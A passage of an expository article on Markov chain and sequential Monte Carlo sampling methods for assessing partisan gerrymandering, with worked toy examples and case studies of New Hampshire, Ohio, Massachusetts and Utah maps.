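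The simplest chain for maps changes one precinct at a time. It picks a precinct on the border between two districts, moves it to the neighbouring district, and keeps the change if the new plan meets the rules. In the basic version that DeFord and colleagues describe, a plan's long-run share of the sample is proportional to the number of possible moves along its borders, so plans with long borders come up more often. *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, 2016) gives every valid plan the same share by making the chain stay at the current plan for some steps, more often at plans with fewer possible moves.

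Researchers can also aim a flip chain at another target with the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Suppose the current plan is ξ, the proposed plan is ξ′, and Q(ξ, ξ′) is the chance of proposing a move from the first to the second. The chain accepts the move with probability

min{1, [π(ξ′) Q(ξ′, ξ)] / [π(ξ) Q(ξ, ξ′)]}

and otherwise stays where it is. If moves in both directions are equally easy to propose and the new plan is half as likely under the target, the chain accepts it half the time.

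The stationary distribution of a flip chain is known, but two problems remain. First, giving every plan equal probability produces mostly strange maps, because there are far more ways to draw a winding border than a short one. On a 6-by-6 grid with four districts, a plan can cut between 12 and 28 edges, and more than 93% of all plans cut at least 21.

The other problem is that flipping is slow. DeFord and colleagues divided a 100-by-100 grid into ten districts, starting from vertical stripes, and ran two imaginary elections on it. A party with 40% of the vote held the top 40 rows in one election and the leftmost 40 columns in the other. Turning the grid by 90 degrees changes one election into the other, so a good sample should give the party about the same range of seats in both. After a million flips, the party was still winning four seats in almost every plan in one election and none in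 the other, because the starting stripes had determined the result. With the researchers' own method, 10,000 steps gave three to five seats in both.

Practitioners have tried to speed up flip chains. Herschlag, Ravier and Mattingly used simulated annealing for their Wisconsin ensemble, which lets the chain move freely at first and then gradually tightens the criteria. When DeFord and colleagues tried a version of this on Tennessee and Kentucky, the districts grew long tendrils and then shrank back almost to their original positions. These experiments show a risk of the technique, but they don't establish an error in any particular ensemble because they did not copy the exact settings used in any lawsuit.

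Strict population rules can also make every flip illegal. In the nine-precinct state, moving any precinct leaves districts of four, two and three precincts, so the chain never leaves its first plan.

### ReCom

DeFord, Duchin and Solomon's alternative, called recombination or ReCom, redraws two whole districts at each step:

1. Pick two neighbouring districts and merge them.
2. Draw a random spanning tree of the merged area. This is a set of edges that connects all its nodes without forming a loop.
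3. Look for an edge whose removal would leave two parts of nearly equal population. If there is none, draw another tree.
4. Remove that edge (or one chosen at random, if there are several) and make the two parts the new districts.

Removing any edge from a tree leaves exactly two connected pieces, so the new districts are always contiguous. Suppose the districts in the nine-precinct state are currently its three rows, and the algorithm merges the lower two. The six merged precincts have 15 spanning trees, and nine of these can be cut into equal halves. Three restore the original rows, three produce the districts deg and fhi, and three produce dgh and efi, so the three possible plans are equally likely.

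ReCom also tends to produce compact districts, because compact areas have more spanning trees. Four nodes in a square have four spanning trees, while four in a row have only one. The difference grows with district size. DeFord and colleagues compared two ways of dividing a 50-by-50 grid into two districts, and found that a ReCom step would be more than 10^900 times as likely to choose the compact division as the winding one, which had been produced by flips.

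With two districts, a plan's long-run share under ReCom is proportional to the number of spanning trees in the first district, times the number in the second, times the number of edges between them. Nobody has found a formula for three or more districts. The shares are then close to the spanning tree distribution, in which a plan's probability is proportional to the product of its districts' spanning tree counts, but they also depend on details of the program.

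In the nine-precinct state, if the program chooses which districts to merge by picking a cut edge at random, all ten plans come up equally often. If it instead picks any pair of neighbouring districts with equal probability, each striped plan comes up 2/28 of the time and each of the other eight comes up 3/28 of the time. The diagonal party then wins its seat 43% of the time instead of 40%. The difference is harmless here, but without a formula it is hard to know how large it would be on a real map.

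### Reversible ReCom

In *Spanning Tree Methods for Sampling Graph Partitions*, Cannon, Duchin and colleagues (2022) changed ReCom so that it samples from exactly the spanning tree distribution. Their version stays at the current plan if the two districts it picks are not neighbours or if the tree has no balanced cut. Otherwise, it accepts the new plan with probability 1 divided by the number of edges between the two new districts.

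These extra refusals make the chain reversible, which means that in the long run it moves from any plan to another exactly as often as it moves back. In the nine-precinct state, the chain moves from the three rows to the plan abc, deg, fhi if it picks the lower two rows (probability 1/3), draws a suitable tree (3/15) and accepts the result (1/3). The product is 1/45. The chance of moving back is also 1/45, so the two plans must have equal shares. This agrees with the target, because each three-precinct district has exactly one spanning tree.

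The reversible version of ReCom is slower because it rejects most proposals on real maps. Cannon and colleagues expect ordinary ReCom to remain more popular and suggest using the reversible version to check it. They tested the reversible version on a 7-by-7 grid with seven districts, where a computer can list every plan. After a million steps, which took less than ten seconds, the sample's distribution of cut edges was nearly identical to the true one. Comparing a sample with a complete list is the strongest check available, and *The Essential Role of Empirical Validation in Legislative Redistricting Simulation* (2020) describes how to list the plans of small maps efficiently.

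For a full-sized state, researchers instead start several chains from very different plans and check whether the results agree. Cannon and colleagues did this for Virginia's 11 congressional districts. Three runs of a million accepted steps gave similar party vote shares in every district.

Agreement between runs is reassuring but not conclusive, because no one has shown that ReCom can reach every valid plan of a real state. *Connectivity of Districting Metagraphs* (2026) proves that it can for three equal districts on a grid with three rows, and there are similar results for other regular grids. Cannon and colleagues also report an exception on a 6-by-6 grid with 12 equal districts, where no ReCom move leads into or out of two of the 80,092 plans. Letting each district gain or lose one cell allows ReCom to reach and leave both plans, and raises the total number of plans to more than 4.5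 billion.

ReCom can also be very slow in the worst case. *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* (Gold, 2026) constructs three-district plans in which almost no spanning tree of any merged pair has a balanced cut. The expected number of steps to leave such a plan grows exponentially with the size of the grid. Gold deliberately gave these plans long, thin corridors to cause this, so they provide little evidence about ordinary maps. But they rule out a general proof that ReCom mixes quickly from every starting plan.

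### Sequential Monte Carlo

McCartan and Imai's method, sequential Monte Carlo, builds many plans in parallel, one district at a time, instead of moving from one plan to the next. It starts with thousands of copies of the undivided state. In each copy, the algorithm draws a random spanning tree and cuts off one district of the right population. It discards failed attempts, weights the remaining partial plans, and draws the next generation from them according to those weights. The process repeats until every plan is complete.

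The weights correct for plans that the procedure produces too often or too rarely. For example, the algorithm can build each of the eight L-shaped plans in six orders, but it can build the three-row plan in only four, because cutting off the middle row first would leave two disconnected pieces. Without a correction, the striped plans would be too rare, so the algorithm divides each plan's final weight by the number of orders in which it can be built.

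The target distribution is explicit:

π(ξ) ∝ e^(−J(ξ)) τ(ξ)^ρ

for plans that are connected and within the population tolerance, and zero for all others. Here τ(ξ) is the product of the districts' spanning tree counts, and the researcher chooses ρ. With no other penalties, ρ = 1 gives the spanning tree distribution and ρ = 0 makes all valid plans equally likely. Higher values favour more compact districts.

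McCartan and Imai prove that averages from the weighted sample approach the true values as the number of plans grows. The typical error shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many plans. The method does not need a chain that can reach every plan. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many plans, and strict extra criteria can leave a few plans with most of the weight, so they recommend several independent runs. In their tests on Pennsylvania and on a small map whose possible plans had all been listed, the method was more efficient than a leading Markov chain method.

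### Newer chains with a chosen target

Ordinary ReCom cannot use the Metropolis–Hastings rule in practice, because the probability of the reverse move is too hard to compute. *Metropolized Forest Recombination for Monte Carlo Sampling of Graph Partitions* (2019), from Mattingly's group, introduces a version that stores a spanning tree for each district along with the plan. The program can then calculate the probability of each move in both directions and target a stated distribution. The chain still proposes the kinds of districts that come from cutting random trees, so it rejects nearly every proposal if the target distribution favours other kinds.

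*A Cycle Walk for Sampling Measures on Spanning Forests for Redistricting* (DeFord, Herschlag and Mattingly, 2025) describes a chain whose changes vary more in size. The Cycle Walk adds two edges between the trees of neighbouring districts, which creates a single loop. It then removes two edges from the loop so that the two new trees have balanced populations. Depending on which edges it removes, a few precincts change districts or many do. In the paper's experiments, the Cycle Walk sampled well from targets much closer to the uniform distribution than earlier tree-based chains could.

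McWhorter, Hammond and colleagues (2026), in *Redistricting from the Bottom Up*, use a newer method called the marked edge walk, which stores one spanning tree of the whole state and marks the edges to remove. They chose it because it let them target a specific number of cut edges, regardless of spanning tree counts.

### Comparing a real plan with the ensemble

In *Free Elections in the Free State*, McWhorter and DeFord (2025) applied the method to New Hampshire's State Senate, which has 24 districts, and its Executive Council, which has five. They used ordinary ReCom on a graph of precincts, with population tolerances of 5% for the Senate and 1% for the Council. State law requires mapmakers to keep towns whole, so they adjusted the random trees to make cuts inside a town less likely. To check the results, they started chains from 11 different plans, including the real one, and measured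 how much the resulting distributions differed.

McWhorter and DeFord then applied the votes from eight elections, three for president and five for governor, to every plan. They used several elections because data from one race can be misleading in New Hampshire, where many people split their tickets. In 2020, the Republican candidate for governor won by more than 30 points while Joe Biden won the state by 7.

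An auditor can then find the real plan's percentile rank, the share of plans in the ensemble that score below it. Seats are a crude score when there are only five districts, so McWhorter and DeFord also used the mean–median score, which is a party's average vote share across districts minus its median share. If a party wins 70%, 45%, 44%, 43% and 43% in five districts, its average is 49% and its median is 44%, so its score is +5 points. A positive score is a sign that the map packs the party's voters.

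On the Executive Council, most sampled plans slightly favoured Democrats by this measure, but the real plan favoured Republicans in all eight elections. Comparing the real plan with zero would have understated the difference, because New Hampshire's political geography slightly favours Democrats. The seat counts were less consistent. The real plan gave Republicans more seats than was typical in close elections, but it gave Democrats as many as usual or more in landslides. One heavily Democratic district explains both results. It wastes Democratic votes in a close race but stays Democratic even when Republicans win the state easily. An auditor who counted seats using only the 2020 governor's race would have missed the Republican advantage.

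### A test that needs no proof of mixing

All the Markov chain ensembles above rely on the chain having run long enough, which nobody can prove for a real state. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden found a test that avoids the problem. Start a reversible chain at the real plan, run it for any fixed number of steps, and rank the real plan among all those visited. They proved that if the real plan were itself a random draw from the chain's stationary distribution, the chance that it would rank among the most extreme fraction ε of the walk is at most

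√(2ε)

If the real plan is among the most extreme one in a million, then ε = 0.000001 and the p-value is at most about 0.0014.

The test does not require the chain to mix, because its null hypothesis is that the starting plan already comes from the stationary distribution. If that is true, every later plan does too. An ordinary ensemble starts from an arbitrary plan, so its chain has to run until that plan's influence has faded. The test also does not require that the chain be able to reach every valid plan.

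The proof is short. Let r be the chance that the first plan in a walk of k steps is the single most extreme. Now take any plan along the walk. The steps after it form a random walk that starts there. Because the chain is reversible, so do the steps before it, read backwards. Neither stretch is longer than k steps, and once the plan in the middle is fixed, the two are independent. The chance that this plan is the most extreme in both directions is therefore at least r². The walk contains k + 1 plans, of which only one can be the most extreme, so their chances cannot add up to more than 1:

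(k + 1) r² ≤ 1, and therefore r ≤ 1/√(k + 1)

For a walk of a million plans, r is at most 0.001. Extending the same argument to plans that rank near the top but not first gives a bound of √(2ε).

The square root makes the test cautious. With a million independent draws, the top-ranked plan would have a p-value of one in a million, but neighbouring plans in a walk resemble each other, so an unusual rank is weaker evidence. Chikina and colleagues show that no general rule could do much better. For example, if a walker starts at a random point on a huge circle of numbered positions and moves one place left or right at each step, there is about a 0.0004 chance that the starting number is still the lowest visited after a million steps. That is 400 times the chance with independent draws.

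They applied the test to Pennsylvania's congressional map with a flip chain of 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) steps. They used four definitions of compactness and two scores, the mean–median difference and the variance in Democratic vote share across districts. They avoided seat counts because a single flip rarely changes who wins a district. All eight p-values were below 0.0004, and in one run the real map had the highest variance of all the plans visited.

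This is strong evidence that Pennsylvania's map was not a random draw from the valid plans, but it does not show why. A legislature might depart from a random draw to protect incumbents or keep a county whole, if the chain's rules omitted those aims. The test also cannot estimate how many seats each party would win under a typical map. Even after a trillion steps, several districts had barely moved from their original positions, so the plans in the walk were not a representative sample. Estimating the normal range of seats requires an ensemble that no longer depends on its starting plan.

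## How sampling assumptions change the verdict on a map

Even an ensemble that no longer depends on its starting plan still depends on the people who designed it. They make four choices, and each can change whether a real map looks unusual:

- which criteria count, such as whether districts should keep cities whole
- how strictly to impose each criterion, from a mild penalty to an outright ban
- how to weight the plans that pass, either equally or in favour of certain shapes
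- which sampler to use, and how to check that it reaches the target distribution

Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay (2025), in *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles*, measured how much such choices matter. They built 315 ensembles of 20,000 plans each, covering the congressional districts and both legislative chambers of seven states. Raising or lowering the population tolerance by half had almost no effect on any score. Other settings, such as how strongly the program avoided splitting counties, sometimes shifted the partisan scores significantly, but not in a consistent direction.

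Tapp and colleagues measured how much sampling assumptions shift ensembles of Florida congressional maps. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Adding a moderate preference for keeping counties whole produced a distance of 0.3 between the distributions of the Democratic vote share in one closely contested district. Ensembles that differed only in their starting plans were never more than 0.026 apart on any score.

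### Weighting the plans of a 4-by-4 grid

A small grid shows what weighting does. Suppose a state has 16 precincts of equal population in a 4-by-4 grid and must divide them into four connected districts of four precincts. There are 117 ways to do this, and uniform sampling gives each the same probability, about 0.9%.

Under the spanning tree distribution, a 2-by-2 square counts four times as much as any other four-precinct shape. The plan with four squares so has a weight of 4^4 = 256, while a plan with four straight strips has a weight of 1. The weights of all 117 plans add up to 654, so the plan with four squares comes up 39% of the time.

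| Square districts in the plan | Number of plans | Weight of each | Share under uniform sampling | Share under spanning-tree weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 256 | 0.9% | 39.1% |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 12.0% | 34.3% |
| 1 | 24 | 4 | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| 0 | 78 | 1 | 66.7% | 11.9% |

Suppose a minority party has all the votes in the four corner precincts and the majority party has all the others. The majority wins every district 3–1 if each district contains one corner, which happens in 33 of the 117 plans. In the other 84, a strip along an outer edge joins two corners, and that district is tied. The probability that the majority wins every district is therefore 28% under uniform sampling and 62% under spanning-tree weights, although the voters and the districting rules are the same.

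### Why practitioners prefer compact plans

A uniform sample of districting plans is full of winding districts that no legislature would adopt, so we learn little about a legislature's motives by comparing its map with that sample. Spanning-tree weights produce districts that look much more like real ones.

These weights also make sampling easier. *Towards stratified sampling for redistricting plans* (2026) reports that existing samplers reject many proposals and converge slowly when the target distribution moves away from them. This is a reason to use the weights, but it has nothing to do with fairness. O'Sullivan, Imai and McCartan (2026), in *Generalized Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling for Redistricting Simulation*, acknowledge that the usual setting, ρ = 1, has "no normative significance". They advise researchers to check the sampled plans with other measures of compactness, such as the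 Polsby–Popper score.

Researchers can change ρ, but as a rule of thumb, O'Sullivan and colleagues expect performance to suffer heavily when it is below 0.7 or above 1.3. Even within that range, raising ρ from 0.7 to 1.3 increases the four squares' share of the sample on the 4-by-4 grid from 17% to 65%.

Anyone who uses spanning-tree weights assumes that a neutral mapmaker would prefer compact plans to roughly the degree these weights imply, and that counting trees is a reasonable way to measure compactness. The count depends on how the area is divided into precincts as well as on the district's shape. A border through a city with many small precincts cuts more edges than an equally long border through farmland, so it usually lowers a plan's weight more. Since Democrats tend to live in cities, the weighting can affect how many seats each party wins even though it uses no party data.

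Uniform sampling assumes that a neutral mapmaker would be as likely to choose any one winding plan as any one compact plan. That is hard to believe when state law requires compact districts. A moderate preference for compact plans is easier to defend, but no law specifies exactly how strong that preference should be.

### Checking samplers against complete lists

A well-chosen target distribution helps only if the sampler draws from it accurately. *The Essential Role of Empirical Validation in Legislative Redistricting Simulation* tested two kinds of sampler, a Markov chain and the random-growth method that builds plans from scratch, on maps small enough for a computer to list every plan.

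The main test divided 70 Florida precincts into two districts. This can be done in 44,082,156 ways if each district must be connected, and 717,060 of those plans have district populations within 1% of equal. The researchers scored each plan by how unevenly it spread Republican voters across the districts, then compared the true distribution of scores with each sampler's. The Markov chain closely matched the true distribution at every level of population balance and compactness they tried, while the random-growth sampler failed to match it at any level, even with a million draws.

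One map might be a special case, so they repeated the test on 200 maps of 25 precincts. If a sampler works, the p-values from comparing its sample with the full list should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the random-growth sampler, the p-values were close to zero on nearly every map. The Markov chain did much better, though not perfectly. In practice it would be adjusted to each map, but in this test it was not.

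For Iowa's 99 counties, the researchers drew 500 million plans at random, with equal probability, as a substitute for a complete list. The Markov chain again matched the reference sample well, and the random-growth sampler did not. But only 300 of the 500 million plans had district populations within 1% of equal, so the test was much less precise under realistic population rules.

These results support the complaint that maps built from scratch may not represent any known distribution. They don't show that an ensemble of such maps led to the wrong verdict in a particular lawsuit, because a real map could be extreme enough to stand out anyway. A sampler that works on 250 precincts, the largest map in the study, could still fail on Wisconsin's 6,895.

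### The dispute over chains that have not mixed

Chikina, Frieze and Pegden's test avoids this problem by ranking a map only among the plans that a random walk visits when it starts from that map. Wesley Pegden used the test as an expert witness in the Pennsylvania lawsuit, and called the state's map "a gross outlier with respect to partisan bias" among all possible maps. Wendy Tam Cho, who had testified for the other side, objected to this description in an article with Simon Rubinstein-Salzedo.

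In *Understanding Significance Tests from a Non-Mixing Markov Chain for Partisan Gerrymandering Claims*, Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo used 25 Florida precincts, which can be divided into three connected districts with populations within 10% of the ideal in 927 ways. They ran two flip chains, which change the district of one precinct at a time, for 10,000 steps each from different starting plans. One chain reached 486 of the 927 plans. The other moved back and forth between only two, because any other single-precinct change would have broken a rule.

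The first chain never reached the plans with the highest partisan scores. A plan scoring 0.16 was near the top of those the chain could reach, so the test would flag it as an outlier even though its score was ordinary among all 927 plans. The test could also miss an isolated pair of plans that both scored near 0.23, which is extreme in the full set, because it would compare each plan only with the other.

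Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo accept the theorem but object that a map can be extreme among its neighbours without being extreme among all maps, and that a judge may not realise the test measures only how extreme a map is among its neighbours. In *Understanding Our Markov Chain Significance Test*, Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2019) replied that Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo's examples show only that the test differs from a comparison with all maps, which the original paper had emphasised. In *Rejoinder to "Understanding our Markov Chain Significance Test"*, Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo said that they did not challenge the test itself, and that courts must decide what it means in law.

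Both sides are right about the mathematics. The p-value is valid because few plans can be so extreme among their own neighbours, and a mapmaker who drew a plan at random would rarely pick one of them. If almost every small change to a map reduces one party's advantage, that is good evidence that someone designed the map carefully. But a court cannot infer the size of the advantage from this evidence.

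Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019), in *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests*, made this distinction part of a new test. For every possible map, they consider how likely it is to rank among the most extreme fraction ε of plans on a random walk that starts from it. A map is unusual if this probability is in the top fraction α of all maps. The researcher runs m separate walks from the real map. If the map isn't unusual in this sense, the chance that it ranks in the extreme fraction on every walk is at most

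(2ε/α)^(m/2)

Suppose a map ranks among the most extreme millionth of plans on all four walks. With α = 0.001, the bound is 0.002² = 0.000004. The researcher can then report two things separately, that the map is among the most extreme 0.1% by this measure and how strong the evidence for that is. The measure still describes a map's position among its neighbours.

A valid test can also miss real gerrymanders. In *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering*, Clark, Glenn and colleagues (2025) created deliberately biased maps of North Carolina and checked how often the newer test caught them. Its success depended mainly on the measure of partisan bias, so a map that passes with one measure could fail with another. The party, election year and chain length made relatively little difference.

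### Plans that trap ReCom

Gold's adversarial plans, published in June 2026, are an extreme case in which a sampler cannot leave its starting point. One plan divides a 264-by-264 grid into three districts of 23,232 cells each. Only two pairs of districts share a border. Merging either pair gives two large regions joined by a corridor two cells wide, with a third region attached to the middle of the corridor by a single cell.

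None of the three regions is big enough to form a district by itself, even with the whole corridor added. To divide the merged area evenly, the two new districts must therefore run side by side along part of the corridor, one in each lane. Apart from the edge that the algorithm removes, any tree edge that crosses between the lanes there makes this impossible. A random spanning tree almost always has several crossings. If each half of the corridor is m cells long, Gold proves that the chance of drawing a tree with a balanced cut is at most

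2 × (8/9)^⌊m/2⌋

where ⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down. At m = 200, this is about 1 in 65,000.

If a researcher started reversible ReCom from such a map, the ensemble would consist almost entirely of copies of it, so the map would look typical. Starting other chains from ordinary plans would reveal the problem. Gold also cites a proof that balanced cuts are much easier to find on well-shaped, grid-like areas.

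### Ohio's three congressional maps

A real state can be hard to sample even without such a trap. Ohio adopted congressional maps in 2021, 2022 and 2025, each with 15 districts. Its constitution limits how mapmakers may divide counties and large cities. *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (Herschlag, Mattingly and Zhou, 2026) first treated all these rules as hard constraints and ran four chains of a sampler related to ReCom. The chains still disagreed after extensive sampling.

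The researchers switched to the Cycle Walk. The new chains could move through plans that broke the county rules, but the researchers checked for compliance every 1,000 steps and kept only the plans that complied. In the main ensemble, fewer than 1% of the checked plans did. After this change, the four chains agreed closely on the compactness and partisan lean of the districts, and together they supplied 20,000 plans.

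The explicit target distribution was based on the spanning tree distribution, with lower weights for edges that cross county lines and higher weights for edges inside cities. It also penalised plans according to how many residents they separated from the district that held most of their city.

The state had not published some of its criteria, so Herschlag and colleagues had to infer them from the official maps. Their first ensemble met only the minimum legal requirements. Every plan in it split at least ten cities or villages, while none of the official maps split more than eight. They concluded that the mapmakers had tried to keep cities whole, and built three more ensembles. One matched the 2025 map, one matched the two earlier maps, and the last protected cities and townships better than any official map did.

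They then applied the votes from 31 statewide contests held between 2016 and 2026. In the 2018 race for governor, Democrats received 47.9% of the two-party vote. With those votes, Democrats usually won five to eight seats under the plans in the main ensemble, and most often seven.

The researchers also measured partisan symmetry, the standard that each party should win the same number of seats for the same share of votes. They shifted the vote in every district by the same amount and compared how many seats each party won when it received between 50% and 55% of the statewide vote.

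| Official map | Democratic seats with the 2018 governor's votes | Sampled plans less symmetric than the map |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 | 383 of 20,000 (1.9%) |
| 2022 | 5 | 16 of 20,000 (0.08%) |
| 2025 | 3 | 4 of 20,000 (0.02%) |

The 2022 map's five seats were within the usual range, but very few plans were less symmetric.

As in New Hampshire, seat counts from a single election can hide an advantage. Democrats won eight of Ohio's 15 congressional seats in November 2026 under the 2025 map. With the votes from that year's US Senate race (52.6% Democratic), they would also win eight seats under this map, the most common result in the ensemble. With the votes for governor (54.2% Democratic), they would win ten, one more than the most common result.

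Herschlag and colleagues attribute this to where the map places Republican voters. For every election before 2026, its third-, fourth- and fifth-most Democratic districts contain a larger share of the state's Republicans than the same-ranked districts in 99% of sampled plans. Moving Republicans into these districts helps the party win them in a normal year, but a large enough Democratic swing can overcome the advantage.

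The verdict was similar with all three tuned ensembles, so the state's efforts to keep cities whole do not explain the advantage. However, the 2026 precinct results are partly estimates, and the researchers did not model aims such as keeping incumbents in separate districts. They also acknowledge that the state probably never considered spanning trees when judging compactness.

### Too many criteria or too few

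Matching an ensemble to the map under test can conceal part of the mapmakers' advantage if they gained it through the matched features. For example, if they split a city to crack its Democratic voters, an ensemble that must split as many cities can make their map look more typical than it otherwise would. The Ohio ensemble with stronger protection for cities is a useful check because it does not copy the official maps' splits.

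The error is easiest to see when the contested outcome is itself a criterion for including plans in the ensemble. Suppose the majority party in the 4-by-4 grid adopts a map that wins it all four districts, and critics call the map a gerrymander. If the ensemble includes only plans in which the majority wins all four, 33 plans remain, all with the same result as the adopted map. No map with that result could be an outlier, however the party chose it. The filter on Utah's ensemble raises a similar concern.

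Holding one outcome fixed can still be a good way to test another. Texas Republicans defended a new congressional map by saying they wanted five more Republican seats and had not drawn the map by race. McWhorter and colleagues describe how Moon Duchin tested this defence with a ReCom ensemble. She found that the map's racial results were unusual even among plans with a similar Republican advantage. Experts disputed her thresholds, but the approach makes sense because the question was whether partisanship could explain the racial pattern. The comparison could not show whether the partisan advantage was excessive.

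Leaving out a legitimate aim causes the opposite error. Suppose each row of the 4-by-4 grid is a county and the law requires mapmakers to keep counties whole. The only legal plan is the four horizontal strips, which produces two tied districts. In an ensemble that ignores counties, only 8 of the 117 plans (7%) have two ties. The mapmakers had no choice, yet their map would look fairly unusual. With more precincts and more rules, a fairly drawn map could easily fall much further into the tail.

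Ohio's minimum-criteria ensemble splits more cities than the official maps do, so a difference in seats could come from party favouritism or from the mapmakers' effort to keep cities together. In their Pennsylvania study, Chikina and colleagues deliberately used fairly simple rules and checked that their results were not highly sensitive to the settings. Such a check helps with the rules a researcher has included, but it cannot reveal the effect of an aim that everyone overlooked.

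Statistics alone cannot settle which aims are legitimate. State law settles some cases, since it may require mapmakers to keep counties whole or forbid them to favour a party. For aims that the law neither requires nor forbids, such as protecting incumbents, a researcher can build one ensemble with the aim and one without it.

### Reporting several ensembles

If a map is an outlier both in an ensemble that protects incumbents and in one that ignores them, protecting incumbents does not explain its result. If it is an outlier only in the ensemble that ignores them, the dispute is over whether protecting incumbents was a legitimate aim and whether the mapmakers really had it. A court can examine both questions with evidence from outside the ensembles, such as the mapmakers' instructions and emails.

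Several ensembles are more informative than one only if the researcher reports all of them. Someone who builds 20 ensembles and publishes only the four that support a client can make a fragile result look robust. Choosing the ensembles before scoring the map, and publishing every result, makes this much harder.

Agreement between ensembles also cannot test an assumption they all share. For example, all of the Ohio ensembles give more weight to plans with more spanning trees. Herschlag and colleagues could partly check this against the 104 maps that members of the public had submitted to the state's redistricting commission, because none of them came from their sampler. Only 24 were as compact as the plans in the main ensemble, and a few were extreme, including one that would have given Republicans all 15 seats under the 2020 presidential vote. But when the researchers ranked each map's districts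 from most Republican to most Democratic, the public maps' median Democratic vote share was close to the ensemble's at most of the ranks.

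## Massachusetts and Utah: where midpoint tests and ensembles disagree

Even when several ensembles agree about a map, a simpler test may contradict them. Many popular tests compare a map with a midpoint and need no sampling. In Massachusetts, one of these tests indicates a gerrymander, although no mapmaker could have produced a different result. In Utah, two of them indicated no gerrymander in a map that a judge then blocked as an extreme outlier.

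### Three midpoint tests for maps

The most familiar midpoint is proportionality, under which a party's share of seats should equal its share of votes. In a state with nine seats, a party with a third of the vote should win three.

The partisan bias test asks what would happen in a tied election. The tester takes each district's vote shares from past elections and moves them all by the same amount, until each party has 50% of the statewide vote. If either party would then win more than half the seats, the map is biased in its favour. For a party with a share v_i in district i and V in the whole state, the bias in a state with n districts is

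B = (number of districts where v_i > V) / n − 1/2

A district ends up above 50% after the shift only if it started above the party's statewide share. The test therefore counts the districts where the party does better than it does statewide, regardless of who wins them.

The third test is the mean–median difference, which McWhorter and DeFord used in New Hampshire. It is the gap between a party's average and median vote shares, and its neutral value is zero.

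The last two tests come from partisan symmetry, the standard of equal seats for equal votes that Herschlag and colleagues applied in Ohio. Symmetry does not require proportionality, so a party with 60% of the vote may win 80% of the seats as long as its opponent would also win 80% with 60%.

Experts in both states also used the efficiency gap, which compares how many votes each party wastes on losing candidates or on unnecessarily large wins. If turnout is equal everywhere, the gap is zero when a party with vote share V wins a seat share of 2V − 1/2, so by this measure a party with 60% of the vote should win 70% of the seats.

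### A third of the vote and no seats in Massachusetts

Republicans often receive 30–40% of the two-party vote in statewide elections in Massachusetts, which has nine seats in the US House of Representatives. A proportional share would be about three seats, but by 2018 they had not won a seat since 1994. In *Locating the representational baseline*, Duchin, Gladkova and colleagues (2018) investigated whether gerrymandering was to blame.

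They did not sample any maps. They used the votes from 13 elections for president and US senator to check whether anyone could build a Republican district at all, even from towns scattered across the state:

1. For each town, subtract the Democratic votes from the Republican votes and divide by the town's population.
2. Sort the towns from the highest result to the lowest.
3. Add towns to a group from the top of the list until the group no longer has a Republican majority.

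If the group still has too few people for a district at that point, no Republican district is possible. Any other group with at least as many people would have to replace towns near the top of the list with towns further down, or add more towns from further down, and either change would lower the Republican margin.

In 2000, George W. Bush won 35.2% of the two-party vote in Massachusetts but carried only 31 of its 351 towns. The largest group of towns with a Bush majority had 426,304 people, but a district needed about 705,000. In the 2006 Senate race, the Republican candidate won 30.6% of the vote but a majority in only nine of 2,166 precincts. Duchin and colleagues found five elections in which every possible map would have given Democrats all nine seats.

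The cause was how evenly Republicans were spread across the state. Donald Trump won 35.3% in 2016, almost the same share as Bush in 2000, but his support varied much more from town to town. When applied to his votes, the sorting method finds enough Republican-leaning towns for two districts, or enough precincts for three. These are upper limits, because the method ignores whether the towns or precincts in a district touch.

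The efficiency gap is no better as a baseline here. In five elections, which only partly overlap with the five above, every possible map had a gap of at least 11%, above the 8% that people often treat as a warning sign.

This evidence is stronger than an ensemble, since a sample can show only that a result is rare, but it applies to one election at a time. *Asymmetry in Political Geography and Compactness in Districting* (2021), a study of ten states, reports that Republicans would be expected to win an average of 1.8 congressional seats in simulated maps of Massachusetts. The two results are compatible because some elections allow Republican districts, but the second is a reason not to treat zero seats as the permanent baseline.

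The midpoint tests also disagree with one another. In the same study, the efficiency gap shows a pro-Democratic bias in Massachusetts, while the mean–median difference shows a pro-Republican one. *On measuring two-party partisan bias in unbalanced states* (2020) also reports that some measures show a pro-Republican bias in the state's 2011 map, under which Republicans had won no seats.

### Utah's S.B. 1011

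Utah has the opposite majority, and the choice of test there became a legal question. Dianna Gibson, the state judge who heard the case, recounts the history in *Ruling and Order* (2025). In 2018, voters passed Proposition 4, which banned maps that "purposefully or unduly" favour a party. It ranked the neutral criteria for mapmakers, with equal population first and keeping cities and counties whole second. It also required mapmakers to check their maps with the best available statistical methods, "including measures of partisan symmetry".

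The Legislature repealed Proposition 4 in 2020. The next year it adopted a congressional map that split Salt Lake County, which has more Democrats than any other county in Utah, among all four districts. In August 2025, Gibson ruled that the repeal was unconstitutional and struck down the map. On 6 October, the Legislature passed a replacement, Map C, and a law on how to test it.

That law, the Utah Legislature's *Redistricting Standards* (2025), is better known as S.B. 1011. It told courts to judge whether a congressional map favours a party by three tests:

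- **Partisan bias.** In a tied election, each party must win exactly half of an even number of seats.
- **Mean–median difference.** A party's share in the median district must be within 2 points of its statewide share.
- **Ensemble analysis.** The map must not be too different from an ensemble of at least 4,000 plans, built by sequential Monte Carlo.

The law calculates vote shares by averaging the last three elections for president and for four state offices. Under the law, a map unduly favours a party only if it is asymmetrical and fails the mean–median test.

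### Two maps of a 62% Republican state

Suppose a state has four districts with equal turnout, and Republicans win 62% of the vote. One map keeps a Democratic city together, and another divides it.

| | City kept together | City divided |
|---|---|---|
| Republican vote share in each district | 45%, 67%, 68%, 68% | 58%, 60%, 64%, 66% |
| Seats (Republican–Democratic) | 3–1 | 4–0 |
| Vote shares after a 12-point shift to a tie | 33%, 55%, 56%, 56% | 46%, 48%, 52%, 54% |
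| Seats in the tied election | 3–1 | 2–2 |
| Partisan bias test | Fails as pro-Republican | Passes |
| Median Republican share | 67.5% | 62% |
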